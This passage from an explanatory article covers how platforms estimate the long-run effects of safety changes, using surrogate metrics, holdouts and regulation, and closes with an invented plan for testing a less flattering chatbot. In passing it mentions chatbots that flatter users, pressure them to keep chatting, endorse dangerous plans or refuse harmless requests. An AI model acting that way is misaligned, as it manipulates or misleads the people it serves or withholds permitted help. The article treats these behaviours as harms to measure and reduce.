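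The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the prediction favoured, 79% also had a significant gain over 63 days, a figure called *precision*. Of the versions with a significant gain over 63 days, the prediction identified 65%, which is called *recall*. Working back from these three percentages gives roughly these counts:

| | Significant gain over 63 days | No significant gain | Total |
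|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, based on 14 days | 68 | 18 | 86 |
| Don't launch, based on 14 days | 37 | 975 | 1,012 |
| Total | 105 | 993 | 1,098 |

Few versions were worth launching, so a company that rejected all of them would have agreed with the 63-day decision about 90% of the time, which makes the 95% less impressive. Waiting the full 63 days would have found 37 more improvements. But Netflix would never have launched a version that turned out to significantly harm its own metric, and the predictions were right on average.

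Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing justifies missing some improvements. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find the same total gains, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This makes sense for small ranking improvements, where one good idea can replace another. The argument is weaker for safety changes, because finding a better way to recommend comedies doesn't make up for rejecting a change that protects teenagers.

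The test was also easier than a true long-run forecast. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so over a fifth of the period being predicted had already been observed. Even 63 days may be too short for a slow recovery to show in an average. In the earlier example of a clickbait demotion that recovers, the 63-day average would still be slightly negative, although the daily effect had been positive for a month. An index could predict that average perfectly and still mislead a company about the following year.

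### Why the simplest prediction is hard to beat

Netflix predicted a metric from earlier values of the same metric. The simplest version, an *autosurrogate*, uses the short-run effect on the metric, sometimes multiplied by a fixed number, as the estimate of the long-run effect. If daily users fall by 0.2% in the test, the company assumes they will stay 0.2% lower, or 0.3% lower if such effects usually grow by half.

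Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that more elaborate predictions rarely do much better than an autosurrogate. Effects usually keep their sign, and the long-run outcome often includes the early days. An autosurrogate is also easy to explain. Managers want to know why a prediction changed, and a model with dozens of inputs may not give them an answer they trust. But the participants mostly judged predictions by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is easier than getting the size of an effect right.

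Autosurrogates do not work for every metric. A one-week test has no short version of monthly active users, and people book holidays too rarely for early bookings to be informative. Autosurrogates can also fail for new products and radical redesigns. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early data to decide which customers to target. A surrogate index closely matched the effect on 18-month revenue, while targeting based directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the existing approach.

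The main weakness of an autosurrogate for a safety change is that it can never predict a reversal, because a loss multiplied by any positive number is still a loss.

### Learning from past experiments

Workshop participants preferred to learn the link between proxies and long-run outcomes from past experiments rather than ordinary records. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same amount of free time, so free time can't explain why a change that increased watching also increased retention. With enough past experiments, an analyst can compare their effects on watching and retention to estimate how much retention changes when watching does.

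Chance can still create a false link. If one group happens to contain keener users, it will have both more clicks and more return visits, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that shuffling the group labels, which removes any real effect, would still leave a strong relationship between the two measurements. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment into parts. With two halves and one proxy, the estimate is

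β = Σ (*S*ₐ₁ × *Y*ₐ₂) ÷ Σ (*S*ₐ₁ × *S*ₐ₂)

Here *S*ₐ₁ is experiment *a*'s measured effect on the proxy in the first half, and *S*ₐ₂ and *Y*ₐ₂ are its measured effects on the proxy and the long-run outcome in the second. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they cancel out over many experiments, while the real effect remains because it appears in both halves.

The approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are proxies, and few companies have enough. Even a large collection of experiments may not produce a very accurate proxy. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) analysed 307 tests of a recommender at Google. One candidate proxy changed significantly in 37% of tests but often disagreed with the long-run metric. Another agreed much better but changed significantly in only 6%. The best combination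 of proxies had a correlation of 0.30 with the true long-run effect. Under the paper's statistical model, a correlation of 0.30 gives the right sign about 60% of the time, although that includes many tests whose effects were too small to matter.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that each new test comes from the same population as the old ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. It may be reasonable for another small ranking improvement, but a safety change can alter the same proxy for a different reason.

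### How a growth rule misjudges clickbait

Suppose a company has run many experiments to increase use of its feed, and the results support the rule that 1% fewer clicks means 0.3% fewer daily users in the long run. About 90% of the clicks gained or lost in those experiments were on posts people were glad to have opened, and the rest were on clickbait.

In this invented example, gaining 1% more clicks from worthwhile posts raises long-run daily users by 0.35%, while gaining 1% more from clickbait lowers them by 0.15%. The company doesn't know this because it sees only total clicks.

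| Change | Worthwhile clicks | Clickbait clicks | Total clicks | Predicted daily users | True daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical growth feature | +1.8% | +0.2% | +2% | +0.60% | +0.60% |
| Growth feature that fails | −0.9% | −0.1% | −1% | −0.30% | −0.30% |
| Demotion that removes only clickbait clicks | 0 | −2% | −2% | −0.60% | +0.30% |
| Demotion that replaces half of them | +1% | −2% | −1% | −0.30% | +0.65% |
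| Faulty filter that blocks good posts | −2% | 0 | −2% | −0.60% | −0.70% |

The rule works perfectly for growth features, so checking it against more of them would only increase the company's confidence in it. For the clickbait demotion, it predicts a loss when the actual effect is a gain. It also slightly understates the damage from the faulty filter, so its errors don't always make safety changes look worse than they are.

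The company can't use the old experiments to estimate how each kind of click affects daily users, because those experiments always changed both kinds in the same nine-to-one proportion. To make predictions from separate counts of the two kinds, it needs at least one long experiment that changes clickbait by itself.

The same mistake can make harmful changes look good. Athey and colleagues describe a company that has run informative adverts and learned that people who click on them tend to buy. It then tests a clickbait advert. Clicks rise, so the index predicts more sales, but nobody wants the product. They suggest adding time spent on the seller's website as a second proxy, since people who feel tricked will probably leave quickly.

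Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from. A rule learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking change, and even a rule for notifications can go out of date. At least one participant thought broader measures could work across classes. A sensible compromise is to group experiments by how they affect people. For example, a clickbait demotion may have more in common with a limit on misleading notifications than with a ranking change that shows more videos from friends.

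A proxy can also stop working once a team tries to raise it. One participant described a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but the reason it predicted later use is gone. Similarly, when companion chatbots get extra messages by pressuring people to stay, a rule learned from ordinary product improvements would wrongly treat those messages as signs of future loyalty.

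Long-run effects are also harder to predict when the change is permanent. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* points out that earlier surrogate studies often estimate the long-term effect of a short treatment, such as a job-training course. A demotion or refusal policy, by contrast, stays in place. Someone who gets a fifth mistaken refusal in week ten can't have reacted to it in week two, so no proxy from a two-week test can fully capture that effect. The paper proposes following surrogates over time instead.

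### Asking people about individual posts

A proxy for safety changes should distinguish clicks that people regret from clicks they don't, and one way to do this is to ask them. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (*Retentive Relevance*, 2025) used a short survey after a video to ask users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and asked other users whether a video had been worth their time or matched their interests.

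A model based on users' past behaviour predicted next-day return with 78% accuracy, and adding the answer to the question about returning raised this to 83%. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Neither of the other questions significantly improved the predictions.

Most videos never receive a survey answer, so the researchers trained a second model to predict what each user would say. The feed then promoted videos with a high predicted chance of a positive answer and demoted those with a low one. In a 14-day A/B test, this changed several metrics:

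| Metric | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skips | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |

On these measures, the change had a slightly negative alignment tax because people reported less content and used the platform a little more. But the gain in sessions could have been as small as 0.004%, and the experiment was too short to show whether it lasted. The 2026 version of *Retentive Relevance* describes a link to "short-horizon" retention, whereas the original said "long-term". The demotions were also imprecise. The researchers set the threshold so that, excluding neutral answers, users would have answered negatively about roughly 60% of the videos below it.

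Someone who is anxious about the news or dependent on a companion app might also honestly answer "very likely". Asking whether a video was worth the user's time did not help predict next-day return, but it could still be the better measure of whether the video was worth showing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) suggests using outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control to check whether platforms serve people's long-term preferences.

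### Google's signals of return visits

Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google looked instead for behaviour that predicts more frequent visits months later. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), they followed 2 million infrequent users of a large recommendation platform. Only about 2.3% had become frequent users after five months, so a recommender trained directly on that outcome would have had few successes to learn from.

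The researchers used people's behaviour in the first four weeks to predict who would become a frequent user. Given one person who did and one who didn't, their model ranked the future frequent user higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who had consumed similar numbers of items, the figure fell to between 57% and 63%, so part of the original result probably reflected how active people already were. The two most consistent signals were the variety of topics a person consumed and the time between visits to the homepage.

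The team then tested both signals live by changing the reward that trains the recommender. To test variety, they increased the reward when a recommended item broadened the range of topics a user had recently consumed. A measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visits both rose, and the gains grew during the experiment. Rewarding quick returns to the homepage also increased visits, mostly among infrequent users.

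These live tests matter because the original signals came from ordinary logs. Wang and colleagues argue that a signal that stays important across different groups of users is more likely to cause later visits. But free time could produce the same pattern in every group. The experiments provide better evidence that rewarding these signals increases visits, although the long-term measure was itself a proxy.

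Measuring topic variety could make the assessment of a clickbait demotion fairer, because fewer clicks spread over more subjects would no longer look like a simple loss. But variety is weak evidence that those subjects are good for anyone. For example, the score could rise if a teenager who watched dieting videos began watching gambling videos too.

### Blending a proxy with the main outcome

Companies can often measure the outcome they care about during a short test, but too imprecisely to base a decision on it. Chou (2026), a researcher at Netflix, proposes in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that they combine it with a proxy:

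blended effect = *a* × (effect on proxy) + (1 − *a*) × (effect on main outcome)

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. It should be larger when the proxy and the main outcome have usually changed together in past experiments, and smaller when a test has more users, because the main outcome is then less noisy.

Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 versions in total. The main outcome was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best choice was to rely entirely on clicks. The best weight on clicks was 52% with 5 million users per group, the typical size, and about 10% with 25 million.

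In Chou's simulations, a company that relied on the proxy alone made more false launches as its tests got larger, unless the proxy and main outcome were perfectly aligned. A large test can detect even a tiny effect on clicks, including one unrelated to plays. Blending reduces this problem by shifting weight to the main outcome.

Blending the two metrics would not make the invented clickbait demotion look beneficial. The demotion lowered clicks by 2% and eventually raised daily users by 0.3%. Even if the whole gain in daily users appeared during the test, Netflix's weights for 5 million users would give a blended effect of −0.9%. The blended effect is positive only if clicks get less than 13% of the weight. Netflix's weights for 25 million users would give about +0.07%, but that also assumes the whole gain appears during the test, and most of it probably would not appear within two weeks.

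Chou's method assumes that all experiments come from one distribution, so a company should estimate separate weights for experiments that change quality. If clicks and return visits have usually moved in opposite directions in those experiments, the method gives clicks no weight, and the company decides based on the measured effect on return visits.

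## Holdouts and other long experiments

A company needs to run at least a few long experiments to check its predictions of long-run effects. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that run some tests of single features for three months or more. The public examples are tests of adverts at Google, notifications at Facebook, badges at Pinterest and prices at Airbnb. Safety teams can use similar designs, but some are of very little use for measuring the cost of a particular safety change.

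### Six designs

| Design | What the company randomises | What it compares | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long test of one change | Users | Users with and without the change | Total effect of the change |
| Cumulative holdout | Users | Users who get every new feature and users who get none | Combined effect of all the launches |
| Removal of one component | Users | The full product and the product without one protection | What that protection adds to the others |
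| Delayed enforcement | Posts | Rule-breaking posts removed at once and after a delay | Views that prompt removal prevents |
| Randomised groups or regions | Communities, cities or creators | Whole groups with and without the change | Effects that spread between people |
| Staggered rollout | Start dates | Users who have the change and users still waiting for it | Effect until the last group starts |

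A long test of one change is the easiest to interpret, because the company intends the two groups to differ in only one way. A cumulative holdout covers many changes at once. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* says companies typically keep 1–5% of users on the old version of some part of the product while everyone else receives new features. With such holdouts, Spotify has found features that each did well in their own A/B test but together made things worse over several months.

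The same mixing makes a cumulative holdout a poor guide to the effect of one safety change. Suppose a company launches eight growth features and a clickbait demotion, and daily use ends up 2.7% higher than in the holdout. Each feature could have added 0.4% while the demotion reduced use by 0.5%, or each could have added 0.275% while the demotion added 0.5%. Many companies also exempt bug fixes and legal requirements from their holdouts, and Spotify notes that withholding a critical safety feature may be unacceptable. If the holdout group also receives the safety changes, the comparison can't measure their effect.

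Removing one component avoids this problem, and Facebook's two-year test without several quality terms was of this kind. But the result of removing a component depends on what else is in place. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of scam posts independently, so together they let through 1%. Switching off either one lets through 10%, so the test would show it blocking only 9% of scams, although it would block 90% if it were the only filter. A company that tested each filter this way could wrongly conclude that it needed neither.

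Delayed enforcement randomises posts instead of people. If rule-breaking posts get 200 views on average when moderators remove them at once and 5,000 when they wait a week, prompt removal prevents 4,800 views per post during that week. The method is almost useless for measuring the effect on retention, because each user sees very few of the delayed posts.

Randomising whole communities or cities captures effects that spread between friends, but it takes many more people. If each group contains *m* people, and a share ρ of the variation in the outcome lies between groups, the company needs

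1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times as many people as in an ordinary test. For towns of 10,000 people and a ρ of just 0.001, that is 11 times as many. A test with only a few regions can also go wrong because of a local election or a storm.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google experiment on a very large short-video platform that randomised videos as well as users. Users saw only videos from their own arm, and all of a creator's videos were often kept in the same arm. Each arm had the same share of users and videos, for example 5% of each, because 5% of users spread over the whole catalogue would hardly have changed any video's audience. The treatment reserved some slots for new and rarely seen videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos reached high levels of positive interaction after leaving those slots. Creators in the treatment arm also produced more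 videos that found an audience, which widened the gap over time.

An ordinary A/B test would have missed that growth, since both groups of users would have seen videos from the same pool. This design could also show whether a clickbait demotion leads creators to write more honest headlines. But a feed drawn from 5% of the usual videos is probably less appealing than the real one, and that could change how users respond.

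In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the change, but at different times. If a company randomly assigns users to start in January, March or May, then by late April the first group has had the change for nearly four months and the last group has not had it at all. Once the last group starts, no users are left without the change for comparison. The order has to be random, because a company that starts with the countries where it expects the least trouble will confuse the effect of the change with differences between countries.

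### How Google isolated user learning

Google's Search Ads team developed a way to measure the effect of what users have learned separately from their immediate reaction to a page. People who see or click on poor adverts become less inclined to click on adverts, which the team calls "ads blindness". Good adverts make people more inclined to click.

Simply running a test for longer did not solve the problem. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that changing the adverts has a large direct effect on clicks, and this effect drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Even small drifts can hide the much smaller effect of learning. The team tried to adjust for the drifts with statistical models and found it "basically impossible".

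Instead, they gave both groups identical adverts after the treatment had run for months, in what they call a *post-period*. In an invented example, one group sees extra adverts for three months, and then both groups see the normal number. If the first group now clicks on 2.85% of adverts and the other on 3.00%, the 5% gap comes from what the users experienced earlier, because the pages are now the same. A similar comparison before the treatment shows whether the groups were already alike.

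A post-period gives no result until the treatment ends, so the team added a design called *cookie-cookie-day*. A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser. Google shows one set of cookies the new adverts every day. Each day it also draws a new random set from a large pool that almost always gets the old adverts, and shows that set the new adverts for that day only. On any given day, both sets see the same adverts but have different histories, so the difference in their behaviour shows how much users have learned so far.

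Google followed ten changes to the number and ranking of its adverts in this way. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, and curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that whether willingness to click rose or fell depended on the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked, judged by the advert's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to.

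These studies changed what Google launched. In 2011, Google altered the auction that decides which adverts appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, giving up immediate revenue because a long experiment had shown that the adverts were reducing users' attention. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the effect on both users and the business as positive, though they give no revenue figure.

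Studies usually took about three months each, so the team had few results to build a model from, and some of those came from similar treatments. The effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict than those of changes to the adverts. Because the experiments randomised users, they also couldn't measure how advertisers would respond.

For a safety change, the company has to choose which version both groups get in the post-period. Giving both groups the safer version measures learning as well as giving them the old one, and doesn't take a protection away from people who already have it.

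### Nine years without adverts on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no adverts to a random 0.5% of its users, without telling them, to provide a clean comparison group for its experiments. In 2022, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this group to find out whether adverts make Facebook less valuable to its users (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). They surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the group without adverts. Participants chose, with real incentives, between keeping Facebook and being paid to give it up for a month.

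Users with adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users without them, but wanted almost as much money to give it up for a month ($31.04 compared with $31.95). The difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error ran from a loss in value of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25.

The result rules out adverts destroying a large part of Facebook's value for the average user, but it doesn't quite establish that people can spend less time on a service without valuing it less. If the value had fallen by 9.4%, as the time did, the drop would have been $3.00, which is just inside the margin of error. The researchers calculated that the survey could reliably detect only a difference of $3.18 or more, about 10% of Facebook's value.

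The survey could reach only people who still used Facebook in 2022. If adverts had driven many people away, those who remained in the group with adverts would be unusually tolerant of them. Collis and colleagues found that the groups with and without adverts were similar, including in how long they had been on Facebook, and concluded that such losses were not a concern. The similarity is reassuring but doesn't rule out a problem, because new and old users might have left at similar rates.

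Most long holdouts measure only activity, but Facebook's holdout shows that a company can add a survey years later and get a rough estimate of user welfare. A safety team could do the same with a group that has had a stronger or weaker filter for several months, if there is a record of who was in which group.

### What goes wrong over several months

People who stop using a product disappear from any average taken over active users, so driving people away can look like an improvement. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, half use a chatbot six days a week and half use it one day a week, for an average of 3.5 days. If a new filter drives away ten of the light users, the average among those who remain rises to nearly 3.8 days, even though total use has fallen. Counting everyone assigned to the group, with a zero for each person who has left, corrects this error.

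Companies can also lose track of who is in which group. Someone who clears their cookies or changes phone may be counted as a new person and put in the other group, which makes the measured difference smaller than the real one. The people a company can follow for three months may also be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that long-lived cookies don't explain their results, since there is no obvious reason why such a bias would depend on the quality of adverts. Tests that should have shown no effect showed none, and stronger treatments had stronger effects. The effect was therefore probably real, but people who clear their cookies might still have learned at a different rate. Randomising signed-in accounts reduces the problem.

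Companies often keep changing the product during a long test, as Facebook may have done during its two-year test. Sigerson and colleagues list how to estimate the finished version's effect from such a test as an open question. Separate short tests of each change might help.

Machine learning can change a treatment even when engineers don't modify it. Suppose 1% of users have a feed that demotes clickbait, and one ranking model learns from everyone's clicks. That model learns almost entirely from the ordinary feed, so the test doesn't show how it would adapt after a full launch. A separate model trained only on the 1% would have a hundredth of the data and probably make worse recommendations, and analysts would mistake this for an effect of the demotion. A fairer test would give each group its own model and train both on equal amounts of data, although both would still differ from the model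 the company eventually launches.

Long experiments also require engineers to maintain two versions of the product, and if the new one is better, the comparison group goes without it. Facebook has given up advertising revenue from one in every 200 users for this kind of experiment. Companies therefore tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. A few well-chosen holdouts can still be worthwhile, because each can also test whether the company's short-run predictions were right.

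### Withholding a protection

A holdout from a safety change leaves some people exposed to a harm the company believes it can reduce. Meta "holds out" a small subset of rule-breaking posts from immediate enforcement to learn how much its enforcement reduces people's exposure to such posts. To limit the harm, it acts on every held-out post within seven days and never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation.

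The rule clearly limits exposure, but a week is too short to show whether people trust the service more or use it less. At the other extreme, TikTok reportedly ran an experiment on about 15 million Americans. A few hundred thousand people in each group would normally have been enough to detect a 0.5% drop in use.

The best argument for withholding a protection is that nobody knows whether it works. A filter might block more support groups than abuse, and a company that never tested it could keep harming people despite its good intentions. This argument is strong before a launch and weakens as evidence of a benefit builds up. It doesn't apply when a company already has good evidence that a change prevents serious harm and only wants to know how much the change will reduce usage.

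Several designs reduce the exposure. A company can give everyone the standard protection and a random group something stronger. Nobody loses an existing safeguard, and the test measures the extra protection's drawbacks and the harm it prevents, though it doesn't measure the effects of the standard protection. If a company can't deliver a protection to everybody at once, it can choose the order at random, which is fair and provides a comparison group until everyone has the protection.

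Unequal groups can also roughly halve the number of people who go without a change. Comparing 200,000 people without it to 9.8 million with it gives about the same precision as comparing two groups of 392,000. In any design, people who show signs of a crisis can receive the same help whichever group they are in.

### Proposals and legal requirements

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert group proposes requiring platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit the experiments to an independent audit. In its guide for European policymakers, the institute argues that publication would change what companies build, because the public could see when a year of product changes had left users less satisfied than those who never received them. It suggests that the European Union's Digital Services Act already provides a basis for these requirements,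 since Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks and Article 37 requires independent audits.

One objection to this proposal is that a holdout from a whole year's changes couldn't isolate the effect of a single safety change, so a regulator interested in safety would also need tests of individual components. Another is that after a year, the old version may be so different from the current product that comparing them means little. Exempting safety changes from the holdout would remove the part of the result that regulators care about most, but including them would leave some users less protected for a year.

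Companies could also choose flattering measures. If a company judged a holdout by retention, a feature that made people compulsive users would look like a success. The institute proposes that platforms disclose how they measure long-term value to users and publish estimates of harm to groups at particular risk, which would address part of this problem. An auditor would still need enough access to confirm that the company had assigned people at random and reported the outcomes it chose at the start.

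Existing rules are much less demanding. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to user services* (2026) recommend that services with a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal harm collect safety metrics when they run live tests of their recommender systems. For each version tested, the company should record how many posts it identified as illegal after a complaint, how often people saw them, and how many people did. It should also log the results and which version it chose, and make the log available to staff who work on later changes. The document is a consolidated draft from June 2026. Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* shows that the regulator has since replaced its codes for these services twice, at the end of September and in early November.

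The draft sets no minimum length for a test and doesn't call for a holdout. A test only has to last long enough for people to complain. Counting complaints will miss illegal posts that nobody reports and lawful but harmful ones, such as misleading headlines. Companies that follow the codes count as complying with the relevant duties, but they may take other measures if they record how those measures meet the law.

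The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) require platforms to describe on their websites every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, but don't require any particular tests. Each description must include the experiment's effects on how much people view or engage with posts that users consider low quality, posts that go against their stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. On a large platform, this could cover thousands of tests a year. The law sets no minimum length for experiments, so a company could comply fully while publishing only two-week results.

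NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to block the requirement as a violation of free speech, according to Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*. MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues* reports that the association compares ranking algorithms to editorial decisions. Any American law that forced platforms to publish their holdouts would probably face a similar objection. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* amended the section in 2026 but kept the clause on experiments.

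### A plan for one chatbot change

Suppose a company has built a version of its chatbot that flatters users less, and wants to know how much less people would use it and how much harm it would prevent. The company could randomly assign 1.8 million accounts to four equal groups for 17 weeks. The results in this example are invented.

| Group | Weeks 1–13 | Weeks 14–17 | Active days per person in week 14 |
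|---|---|---|---|
| A | Current version | Current version | 3.000 |
| B | Current version | Less flattering | 2.979 |
| C | Less flattering | Current version | 3.006 |
| D | Less flattering | Less flattering | 2.991 |

The total effect after three months is D − A, a loss of 0.009 days or 0.3%. The four groups also divide this total into two parts:

immediate effect = [(B − A) + (D − C)] / 2 = −0.018 days, or −0.6%

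learned effect = [(C − A) + (D − B)] / 2 = +0.009 days, or +0.3%

In week 14, groups A and C use the same version but have different histories, as in Google's post-period. The same is true of B and D. Groups B and C have also just switched versions, and the switch itself may annoy people. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out this effect if both switches annoy people equally. The company should measure learning in the first week after the switch, before B and C adjust to their new versions.

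In this example, users dislike the change at first, but half of the lost activity returns as they get used to it. The margin of error is about 0.34 percentage points for the total effect and 0.24 for each part. The immediate loss is therefore clear, the learned gain is barely distinguishable from zero, and the total could range from a loss of 0.64% to a gain of 0.04%.

#### Keeping the comparison fair

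The experiment should run for at least 13 weeks (91 days). If the rule of thumb for feeds also holds for chatbots, about 88% of the learned effect will have appeared by then. But Google found that the effects of mobile adverts were still growing after many weeks, so groups A and D should continue if the gap between the versions is still widening after 13 weeks.

All four groups should use the same underlying model throughout. If the company has to upgrade it, for example to fix a security flaw, it should upgrade every group on the same day and check that the new version still flatters less. The company should not train the model on ratings from the experiment until it ends, or one group's preferences could change what another group receives.

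If group C's chatbot remembers three months of more neutral conversations, it may keep behaving that way after the switch, and the company would mistake an effect of the chatbot's memory for something users had learned. The company could check for this by turning memory off for a random subset of users in every group.

The company should enrol everyone who used the chatbot in the previous three months, including people who don't open it during the test, and record zero active days for each person who leaves. It should also analyse new users separately, because they have no attachment to the old version.

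#### Choosing outcomes and group sizes

Mondaq's *Evaluating online safety measures*, a summary of Ofcom discussion papers, sorts metrics into process, risk and harm, with unintended outcomes as a possible fourth category. The following list, which the company should settle before the test begins, also includes loss of use.

| Type | Measure |
|---|---|
| Process | Share of sampled replies that praise or agree without good reason |
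| Risk | Share of sampled conversations in which the chatbot endorses a dangerous plan, judged by raters who don't know the version |
| Harm | Share of surveyed users who, in the past four weeks, did something they regret because the chatbot encouraged it |
| Loss of use | Active days per week, with zero for people who left |
| Unintended outcomes | Needless criticism, harmless requests refused, users who hide problems from the chatbot |

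The decision would depend mainly on the harm and loss-of-use measures. Suppose active days vary between people with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5% loss. By the usual formula, it would need about 444,000 people per group. If 4% of users report the harm, detecting a fall to 3.6% takes about 38,400 survey answers per group. With 450,000 people in each group and one in ten replying, the company would have 45,000 answers per group. It should also compare response rates between the groups, since people who feel let down by the chatbot may be less willing to answer.

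The whole experiment would involve about 0.2% of a service with 800 million weekly users. A smaller company that only wanted to detect a loss of 2% or more would need about 28,000 people per group for that outcome.

Changes in very rare harms remain difficult to detect. About 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Combining the groups that share a version in the first 13 weeks gives 900,000 people per version, but a 10% reduction would still have less than a 50% chance of showing up in one week's data. The company should report the estimate with its margin of error and run a separate study of people at higher risk, comparing standard with stronger protection.

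#### Stopping and deciding

A small panel outside the product team should check signs of serious harm every week. Seventeen checks at the usual 5% level would make a false alarm quite likely, so the panel could require a result that would arise by luck less than 0.3% of the time (5% divided by 17). If the evidence that one version causes more harm meets that threshold, the panel ends the test and moves everyone to the other version. A single severe incident with a clear cause would also justify stopping.

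An early fall in use should not by itself end the test, because the test is meant to find out whether the fall lasts. The company might set a limit in advance, such as stopping if the entire confidence interval indicates a loss in use of more than 3%.

It also has to decide beforehand how much use it would give up to spare one person from harm. Suppose it chooses 30 active days. Over four weeks, the decision would then depend on

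net benefit = 30 × (people spared) − (active days lost)

The company launches the less flattering version if the net benefit is positive and the lower end of its margin of error is above −50 days per 1,000 users. It rejects that version if the upper end is below zero. In all other cases, it keeps groups A and D running for another 13 weeks.

| Result per 1,000 users over four weeks | Estimate | Margin of error |
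|---|---|---|
| Active days lost | 36 | −5 to 77 |
| People spared from harm | 3.5 | 1.0 to 6.0 |
| Net benefit, in active days | 69 | −17 to 155 |

The company would launch on these figures, even though the range includes a small net loss. If it had valued sparing one person at only ten active days, the estimated net benefit would have been −1, with a range from −49 to 47, and it would have continued the test. The company should publish the value it chose along with the results, so that people who weigh harm differently can redo the calculation.
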